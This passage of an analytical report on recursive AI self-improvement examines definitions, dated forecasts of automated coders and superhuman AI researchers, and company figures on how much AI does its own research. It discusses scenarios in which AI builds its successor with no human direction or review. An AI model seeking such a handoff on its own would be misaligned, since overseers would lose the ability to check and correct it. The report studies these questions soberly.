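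Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better, and 23 of those reported some relevant comparison, but only four compared an earlier procedure with a later one from the same starting point and on matched budgets. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of at least two runs of the whole loop, so some of the reported gains may have been luck.

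A paper with "self-improving" in its title is therefore weak evidence that anything recursive took place. The other 22 claims could still be true, and the comparisons that researchers did make usually favoured the new procedure. The audit is also limited to public papers, so it doesn't cover what the leading companies have measured privately.

A robotics experiment shows that a system can be useful without passing a swap test. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an AI agent wrote programs for simulated robot tasks, such as stacking bowls, and repaired them over several rounds. On object layouts the agent had not seen, each repaired program succeeded about 15 percentage points more often, on average, than a program the agent wrote from scratch in the same round. Most of the advantage seems to have come from having the previous version to build on. Repair made good results more reliable, but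 the best repaired programs were about as good as the best ones written from scratch. The experiment measured whether the programs improved, not whether the agent got better at writing them.

### Whether people have to leave the loop

Yang's objections assume that self-improvement begins only when people are no longer needed to set goals and check results. Older definitions support him. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. More than twenty years ago the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code after proving mathematically that the change would make it more intelligent. By these standards, self-improvement has barely started. Schlak reports that AI has improved small pieces of its own software, including code that affects how fast a model trains, but cannot yet create a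 complete, improved copy of itself.

A research organization can improve itself even if no single program does. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes current progress as researchers combining specialized tools, each of which automates routine work and makes new tasks practical. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole system of AI models, evaluation, training and deployment. In that model, the self-improvement loop can be largely closed while people still do a substantial part of the work, as long as the organization evaluates and uses the AI's contributions efficiently.

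A laboratory where people choose every research goal might use its current model to produce the next one in ten months instead of twelve, then use that one to produce another in eight. Each model would make the laboratory better at producing the next, even though people remained in charge. An AI system might also build a new model entirely by itself, but if the new model were better only at translation, the improvement would not feed back into the research.

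Whether improvements feed back is therefore a separate question from how much of the work people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two in its definitions, which do not require one AI to rewrite itself but also do not treat greater participation by AI as proof of a sustained recursive process. It uses a separate term, "autonomous recursive self-improvement", for the stronger possibility that AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction, and says that anyone using the term should specify where people are still involved and how much.

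This answers part of Yang's case, since the loop can be recursive even if people set the goals. His point about verification is harder to answer, because if people have to check everything, the loop can run only as fast as they can check. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, is more optimistic. He told Der Spiegel that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining, much as image generators improved enormously within a few years. Clune has a financial interest in being right, and his comparison is not very reassuring about verification, because a person can see at once whether a picture looks real, while finding out whether a new training method works may take weeks of computing.

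### Placing the claims on one scale

Because the answer depends so much on where the threshold is set, some researchers have proposed grades of self-improvement. Researchers in China published a preprint in September 2026 that classifies AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people largely lead development at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels are increasingly able to identify their own weaknesses. The researchers' eventual aim is "the last AI built by humans", a system that creates its own successors. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes a five-level scale by Duan and colleagues, probably the same one, which runs from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process.

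RAND's researchers also propose a taxonomy of the relevant activity and name three quantities that no company reports systematically: the share of research that AI automates, the computing power used for experiments directed by AI, and how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. Without these figures, outsiders can place a company on any scale only roughly.

The scale below combines the distinctions in these sources. The Los Angeles Times found both a loose and a strict sense of recursive self-improvement in use at AI companies. The first row of the scale meets the loose sense, and the third comes close to the strict one.

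| What happens | A claim or case of this kind | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves parts of the next AI under people's direction | Clark's description in October 2025 | Widely accepted |
| AI leads a whole development project, using expertise that people supplied | iCoder-27B | One reported case |
| AI sets the research agenda and designs its successor with little human help | Sidley on the next version of Claude | No disclosed system, according to Sarma and colleagues |
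| Improvements feed back strongly enough to keep progress accelerating | "Singularity" as Axios explains it | Not yet, according to Cunningham and colleagues |

The second row describes a coding model with 27 billion parameters. Its developers wrote down their expertise once, as short procedures with reusable code for running established methods on a cluster of chips. According to *iCoder-27B* (2026), an AI agent then made the concrete decisions, ran the work and revised the training recipe after failures. The agent did much more than help with code. The paper calls this development "recursive", but the finished model would pass a swap test only if it could lead a similar project better than the agent that built it. The paper acknowledges that the strongest evidence for self-improvement still comes from limited loops in which someone outside supplies the means of evaluation.

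Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African investor and columnist, made the claim in the third row. He told TechCentral that Claude would design and write the next version of Claude, with human oversight "only at the edges", and concluded that the singularity had started. His evidence is a prediction, and if people at Anthropic still choose the research goals, their role is more than oversight at the edges. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, agreed that self-improvement was the right test but did not think AI had passed it.

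The fourth row does not have to come after the third, because progress can accelerate without full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a rough calculation from existing data. They found that the feedback loops are currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. This is compatible with Amodei's "starting to happen", and it contradicts Altman and Musk only if they meant that a self-sustaining acceleration is already under way.

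### What people still disagree about

Hardly anyone disputes the first row once the terms are defined. Severin Field, who interviewed the 25 researchers, writes in the newsletter The Attack Surface that they accept that AI can improve AI development. The disagreement is over "recursive", meaning whether the improvements compound into a runaway process, and how soon.

The disagreement between Sidley and Rosman also remains, since they chose the same test and reached opposite conclusions. It is partly about facts that companies could publish, such as how often researchers overrule an AI system's choice of experiment. If researchers did so 1% of the time, and the results were no better when they did, their oversight would make almost no difference. If half of the AI's choices were dead ends that only people noticed, Yang would be right that the loop still depends on people.

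People also disagree about what the early stages imply about the later ones. Toner and colleagues observe that some people see the start of the feedback loop Good described in the same use of AI tools that others see as ordinary work with better software.

The choice of threshold also has practical consequences. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats recursive self-improvement as something AI companies are starting to pursue, and uses game theory to analyse whether one party should initiate it when another faces the same choice. That analysis suits a process with a clear starting point. If self-improvement arrives through many small increases in what AI is allowed to do, as one of Field's company interviewees believed, a company may never face a single decision to begin. Regulators who want to require approval would then have to choose which increase triggers it, such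 as the first time a company lets an AI system allocate a set share of the company's computing power without human review.

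## Dated forecasts of AI that can build its successor

Several people and companies have forecast when AI will reach the later stages of self-improvement, and many of their dates fall in 2027 or 2028. The events they forecast range from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that builds the next system without human help.

### Clark's odds and OpenAI's target

In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic thought that self-improving AI had not yet arrived. By May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026), he put the chance of an AI successor built with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his figures imply a 30% chance that it happens during 2028 and leave a 40% chance that it happens later or never. If it has not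 happened by the end of 2027, the implied chance for 2028 rises to about 43% (30 out of the remaining 70).

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Clark and a co-author use "recursive self-improvement" only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide the work AI would have to take over into doing the research, reviewing it, and making decisions such as which experiments to run and which systems to release. They find that AI agents at the leading companies already do most of the research work and much of the reviewing, but people still make the most consequential decisions.

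It is unclear whether Clark meant that a system could do all of this alone or that a company would let it.

OpenAI has published a target date but no probability. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Companies set targets partly to organize their work, so OpenAI could aim for March 2028 even if it thinks it will probably miss the date. People may also still have a role if the target is met. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that automated AI R&D can "involve varying degrees of human supervision", which Clark's event would rule out.

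Pistillo and colleagues also write that the leading companies expect a complete handoff, with no human direction, review or authorization, between 2027 and 2028. If they base this on Clark's odds and OpenAI's target, the claim is too strong, because one co-founder's 60% estimate is not a company's expectation, and an automated researcher working under supervision would not be a complete handoff.

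### The automated coder

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. For most of 2026, its main milestone was the "automated coder". A leading AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The definition compares a company with only AI coders to one with only human coders. Suppose human engineers alone would produce 100 units of working code a month, AI systems alone 110, and the two together 250. The company has an automated coder, because it would rather keep the AI than the engineers. But laying off the engineers would cut its output by more than half, so it has good reason to keep both.

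An automated coder also leaves the choice of research to people. In the experiment with the mathematics-heavy training text, it would take over the four days of programming. The AI Futures Project associates an automated coder with a coding uplift of about 20, which would cut those four days to about a fifth of a day. The whole experiment would then take about 6.2 days instead of ten, because the other six days would not change.

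### From coding to a date

The AI Futures model measures AI capability in effective compute, as METR's forecasting pilot did. It estimates how much effective compute an automated coder requires and when the leading company will have that much. At first, the model's developers relied on METR's time horizon for this estimate, so they had to guess how long a task an automated coder could complete. They now doubt that any finite length is the right answer. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will come faster than the last, which can change the date greatly.

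Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue. They prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so a simplified version of their method subtracts 1 to get the gain from AI and assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

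The result depends heavily on the inputs. With a present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR considers biased downwards, the date would be spring 2029. If the gain took ten months to double instead of five, the date would be early 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest an uplift of 4 and, after a correction by the forecasters, a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about May 2027. That doubling time is shaky because the earlier survey figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean, so part of the apparent growth may come from the change of statistic.

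The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this pattern to the revenue they think a company would have when it reached the milestone. That revenue is a guess, and revenue also depends on more than capability, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

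The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support, because the authors chose the inputs themselves. They tried to do so before seeing the results, but acknowledge they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

Once the automated coder arrives, the model's forecast depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Lifland assumes that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as a median researcher's, so AI that matched the best would get much more progress from the same computers. Many of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected taste to be hard to automate. But according to the August update, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste in preliminary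 results from P-Zero Research, at least on problems whose answers researchers can check.

In the model, progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, and the later milestones come closer together. The August version also accounts for the time needed to train a new AI system before any improvement takes effect, which slows the acceleration somewhat. Each author then adjusts the model's results by hand. Halstead, for example, found its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and reduced it to 60%.

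### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues set their scenario *AI 2027* (2025) in 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, although their medians were later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median. If someone gives an event a 20% chance in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

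Kokotajlo and Lifland have since published medians for several different milestones.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
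| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The superhuman coder of April 2025 was a somewhat harder milestone than the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* required it to complete coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best engineer would need. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model had, even though the switch to an easier milestone should by itself have made the dates earlier. It attributes the delay largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

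The press made the delay look larger. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, relaying a Guardian report, contrasted the original 2027 with a new estimate in the early 2030s, but 2027 was the most likely year and the new estimate was a median. Lifland's own median had moved by about two years, from 2030 to early 2032.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, partly because of new evidence, including METR's results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, which made the milestone easier to reach in the model without changing its definition.

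The August dates were earlier again, by about half a year, but part of the shift may come from a change in what the forecasters were predicting. They now assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible. Their earlier documents had implied an allowance for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some of the forecasters had been ignoring it. Anyone who had made the allowance and then dropped it would give an earlier date even with no new information about AI.

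By August 2026, Lifland's median for automating coding was back at about 2030, where it had been sixteen months earlier, though for a slightly easier milestone. He gave a 10% chance of reaching it by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Halstead's median, in his first forecast, was January 2029.

### The November 2026 update

On 10 November the group changed both its dates and its headline milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update mainly forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors thought this would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

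Kokotajlo's forecast moved a good deal earlier between August and November, although his headline year was 2027 both times. The August date was for AI that can do the coding, and the November date is for AI that can do all the research. In August he had given the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for that milestone fell from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Both of his dates are for the same event, so the new milestone cannot explain the change.

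The main reason for it was METR's report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), METR estimated that scores on the company's internal index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which agrees with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. They stress that this effect is much bigger than making staff 1.7 times as productive, since even very productive staff have to wait for computers.

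METR's figure of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions. At 1.1, the same 80% share would give AI a speed-up of only about 8%, which would remove most of the reason for the new dates.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. A trend in how much research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and a trend in the uplift its staff report gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but the methods are not independent because they draw heavily on evidence from one company.

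The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's full model. The group kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had produced a speed-up that large in fewer than 4% of its simulated futures.

When a measurement contradicts a model this badly, either could be wrong. Selecting only the few simulated futures that match the measurement treats it as correct and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The paper acknowledges part of this problem. It discusses why the model failed, calls that analysis highly preliminary, and warns that it was published in a hurry and may contain errors. It also reports that the date becomes later if the simulations must also match an estimate for May 2026.

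The group had written in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November it calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone reassured by the August figure would have had to reverse their conclusion within three months, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. The August comparison combined many measures, while the November one covered only how much AI speeds up AI progress.

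thezvi welcomed the shift towards earlier dates but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also argued that forecasters who needed METR's report to change their minds should have done so months before, because the companies had already described what was happening.

Even full automation by a superhuman AI researcher need not lead to the explosion in the subtitle. Lifland and colleagues do expect AI to go further, however, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

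Their forecast will also be hard to test if companies follow their call for an industry-wide pause or a much slower pace. If no superhuman AI researcher then appeared in 2027, nobody could tell whether one would have appeared without the slowdown.

### The case for later dates

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam challenges the data behind the early dates, arguing that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicts. Tests must use tasks that someone can mark as right or wrong, and everyday work is messier.

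This is a serious objection to any date based on time horizons, and a reason for caution about METR's finding on test scores at Anthropic. It does not refute that finding, because Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. He and METR may both be right, but about different companies.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work on AI and computing power. If he is right, every method that extends the recent trend through 2027 will give a date that is too early. Cunningham and colleagues mention that such slowing could happen because better algorithms have historically depended on ever more computing power, and shortages of electricity or capital may limit its growth.

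In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy puts AGI about a decade away. He also built the setup for automated experiments that appears on Field's list of milestones. The forecast and the work are compatible, because AI could run many experiments long before it matches people at most intellectual work.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to tportal. He highly doubts that AGI will arrive in three years but "can't absolutely promise" that it won't happen in ten, according to JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting*. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. Marcus and Alexander could therefore agree that such AI will probably not exist in 2028 and might exist in 2034.

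Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His view implies no particular date for automated research. Even if he is right, language models might be good enough at research to help find the different design he thinks AI needs, and so help build their successor.

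### Who makes the forecasts

All these forecasters have a stake in the answer. Clark and OpenAI have inside knowledge but also investors to please, as do the company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed. A forecast of AI that no longer needs people may attract investors, but it may also attract regulators.

The AI Futures Project attracts people who already take an intelligence explosion seriously. Mother Jones describes the wider circle of AI safety forecasters as a small world whose premises many people dispute. These forecasters also rely on one another's judgement. Kokotajlo, for example, chose his five-month doubling time partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement among independent forecasters.

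Close contact has not made them all agree, though. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true, even though Kokotajlo and Lifland had both commented on it. The AI Futures Project also published later dates in December 2025, when its new model produced them. A group interested only in raising the alarm would be unlikely to do that. Sceptics face a similar pressure, since someone who has argued for years that language models will disappoint has something to lose by changing his mind in public.

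### Which forecasts conflict

The last column of the table shows whether people would still be needed in AI research if the event happened.

| Event | Forecaster | Probability or median | Date stated | People still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Lifland and colleagues | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, at full speed | August 2026 | Yes, to choose and judge experiments |
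| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | No, but they might still add something |
| Superhuman AI researcher | thezvi | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | November 2026 | No, but they might still add something |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | No |
| Successor built with no human involvement | Clark | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | No |
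| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Target of March 2028, no probability | September 2026 | Possibly, as supervisors |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 | Undated | Unclear |
| AGI | Karpathy | About a decade away | Undated | Unclear |
| AGI | Marcus | Very doubtful within three years, possible within ten | Undated | Unclear |
| Human-level AI from language models | LeCun | Not a viable path | September 2026 | No forecast |
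| Slower AI progress | Ord | Expected from 2027 | 2026 | No forecast |

Lifland's group and thezvi disagree directly, since they forecast the same event in the same month. But the gap may be small, because one could mean 55% and the other 45%.

Clark's 30% looks much lower than the group's forecast for 2027, but he gave it six months earlier, before METR's report, and he may have allowed for companies slowing down or keeping people in charge. If he still held to 30% in November, and meant only that a system could build its successor alone, the two forecasts would conflict, because a superhuman AI researcher could do at least what the best human team can do, including building the next model.

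OpenAI's target is compatible with almost everything in the table. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is compatible with an automated coder in 2027 and perhaps even with a superhuman AI researcher, if skill at AI research does not carry over to other work. His estimate is much harder to reconcile with a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Alexander's 25% by 2027 is also below that range, even though his standard is easier to meet. He and his former co-authors therefore disagree, unless he has since changed his mind.

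The end of 2027 will test some of these forecasts much more than others. If companies have kept going at full speed and still prefer the best human researchers to AI alone, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about an event they called likely. Clark gave his own event about a 30% chance of happening by then, so if it doesn't happen, that will count little against his forecast.

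## What AI companies measure in their own research work

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier largely because of evidence from inside Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Research progress is hard to measure directly, so most of these figures are based on code, finished tasks or employees' impressions of their own speed.

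### Who writes the code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its production systems. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. By November 2026 it was above 90%, Pistillo and colleagues report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a share similar to Anthropic's 80% in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives earlier figures of over 25% of new code at Google and 20% to 30% at Microsoft. Google later put its share at 75%.

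These percentages are hard to compare because companies may differ in what they count as AI's work rather than a person's. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes Anthropic's 80% as code that Claude wrote or helped to write. If an engineer plans a program in detail and Claude writes the code, all of it may count as Claude's.

People may write as much code as they used to, or more, even when AI writes a high share of the total. Anthropic also reports that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, people wrote the other 20%. By this rough calculation, each engineer could still have been writing up to 1.6 times as much code as before (20% of eight).

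Accounts of the eightfold increase differ on whether the baseline is the first quarter of 2023, the year 2024, or the period from 2021 to 2024. The choice matters little if output per person barely changed in those years. A bigger problem is that more code does not necessarily mean better code, and Anthropic says the figures probably overstate the true gain.

In one of the company's examples, from April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes to the service through which other software uses its models, and errors fell a thousandfold. Its engineers estimated that people would have needed four years to do this without AI. The drop in errors is good evidence that the work was useful. The estimate is less convincing as a measure of time saved, because without AI the company would probably have made only the most important fixes. The fixes were also engineering work, so the example provides little evidence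 about AI's ability to do research.

### Work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which sorts its AI research work into six levels. They run from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The two levels that matter most at present are AL3 and AL4. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result.

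Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated without leading on roughly two-thirds of all the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5.

In the experiment with the mathematics-heavy training text, if Claude were collaborating, it would change the data code when the researcher asked, then set up the training run when she asked for that. If it were leading, she would ask it to find out whether more mathematics helps, and it would return with a result for her to approve. The idea would still be hers, so Claude could lead 100% of the work while people chose every research question.

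Chan and colleagues describe the same 26% as work that AI "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". That sounds close to AL5, but Anthropic's definition of AL4 allows people to correct the AI's course as it works. Someone who read only this description would think Anthropic had given its AI more autonomy than it has.

Claude's ability may also have improved less than the rise from 1% to 26% suggests. If a quarter of all tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would bring them all to AL4, and the share that Claude leads would jump even though it was doing only slightly more of each task. If the remaining tasks are much further from AL4, the share could next rise only slightly even if Claude improves a lot.

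Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings and acknowledges the risk in having AI systems judge AI-generated work. Lenient ratings would make the reported level too high. If a newer model rated more leniently than an older one, that would also explain part of the 25-point increase, though probably not most of it.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's plots show research "becoming closer and closer to fully autonomous". In the same article, John Thickstun said that past attempts to have AI improve AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The index records who carried out a task, not how valuable the idea behind it was, so it cannot settle their disagreement.

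### Harder tasks and research decisions

Anthropic has also measured how often Claude succeeds at coding problems, which a language model sorted into four groups by difficulty. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives the approximate success rates.

| Kind of problem | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | About 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

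The largest gain is on open-ended problems, where neither the solution nor the test of success is clear at the start. This bears on the dispute in the interviews, where many researchers expected AI to stay weak at such work. But without a clear test, the success rate depends on who judges the results. Engineers also choose which problems to give Claude, so the rate could rise because they have learned to avoid those it handles badly, or fall because they now trust it with harder ones.

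Anthropic also measures how much faster Claude can make a piece of training code run, a task with an unambiguous score. The speed-up has risen from about threefold to about 52-fold. This is strong evidence that Claude has become better at optimizing programs, but it does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. How much a program can improve depends on how slow it was to begin with, and a leading company's engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code they use for expensive training runs.

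Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with people's, and the comparison favoured Claude in 64% of cases. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's work for the claim that AI systems can "in some situations" predict better than experts which next steps are worth taking. If the two were equally good, each would win about half the time, so 64% is a real but moderate advantage, provided there were many cases. But if many of the cases came from moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, even a mediocre adviser would look good. Choosing the next step within a project is also a smaller decision than choosing the project.

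The company's most complete demonstration addressed an unsolved problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week. AI agents came close to solving it after working for more than 800 hours in total, according to Business Standard. The two researchers would have worked perhaps 80 hours between them, about a tenth as long as the agents. That makes the result weaker evidence that an agent is a better researcher than a person, though the difference may not matter to a company that can run many agents at once. People also chose the problem. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement about one such project that "[d]irection-setting was the only meaningful role a human played".

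### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration*, the company added that "people still set our research priorities". The claim to have such a system relies on OpenAI's own measurements.

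Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A system that needs this much help can meet the definition, as a human intern can, because the definition allows for direction. But the figure leaves out failed tasks, so agents finish a smaller share of all tasks alone than it suggests. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, if agents succeeded at 80 and needed help with 45 of those, they would have finished 35 alone. Tasks lasting several days presumably need help more often.

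By November, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues. This figure measures how much the agents run. It would rise if they did more research, but also if they spent longer on dead ends or several did the same job.

A single project can distort such a count. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its machine-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The run used about 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays. Pistillo and colleagues therefore argue that ratios of AI effort to human effort will probably be inflated from now on and will not show how much control companies have handed over.

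OpenAI has also published less flattering evidence. Its GPT-6 model fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads the company's chart of real research tasks as flat. A flat line could mean that the models did not get better at these tasks, or it could hide considerable improvement if researchers kept giving the models harder ones. OpenAI could test which explanation is right by giving each new model the same set of old tasks.

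Google has published the least about research. It told outsiders that AI is used "to different degrees depending on the task" in nearly all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas, which could describe almost any amount of use. According to *2027*, by an anonymous blogger called The Random Archivist, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call on 28 October 2026 that AI was already speeding up training and releases. The blogger doesn't say by how much.

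### How fast employees think they are

Uplift measures AI's effect on people's work more directly than code does, and companies mostly measure it by asking their employees. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53 people in August 2025, and found that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks. Anthropic's later figures for self-reported uplift have risen fast.

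| Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|
| Heavy users, for an earlier model | Median of 2, mean above 3 |
| 130 employees, in Anthropic's account of June 2026 | About 4 |
| Employees using Mythos 5, a few months before October 2026 | About 6 |
| Employees using the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 |

The figures in the first row appear in a LessWrong thread by wunan, where a participant suspected that even those were inflated. The October figure is from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which reports that it was double the Mythos 5 figure. Different groups answered in different ways, so the rows do not form a proper trend, but the change in respondents can't easily explain an increase from 2 to 12.

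The October answers came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the company's gain. METR's own finding that progress had roughly doubled does not prove the employees wrong, since a shortage of computing power or a few slow decisions could hold back even staff who were 12 times as productive, but the employees could also be mistaken.

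Engineers are likely to make mistakes when they answer, because they have to imagine how much they would have done without AI, which becomes harder the longer they have worked with it. They may also count work they would never have bothered to do by hand, such as a chart for an internal meeting. That work has some value, but less than the time it would have taken them.

In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the company's earlier surveys be improved with a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the company's argument overlooked a large acceleration that might come before full automation. A survey about whether AI can replace a researcher is of little use for detecting such an acceleration, because research could become much faster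 while every respondent correctly answered "no".

### Measured speed and delivered software

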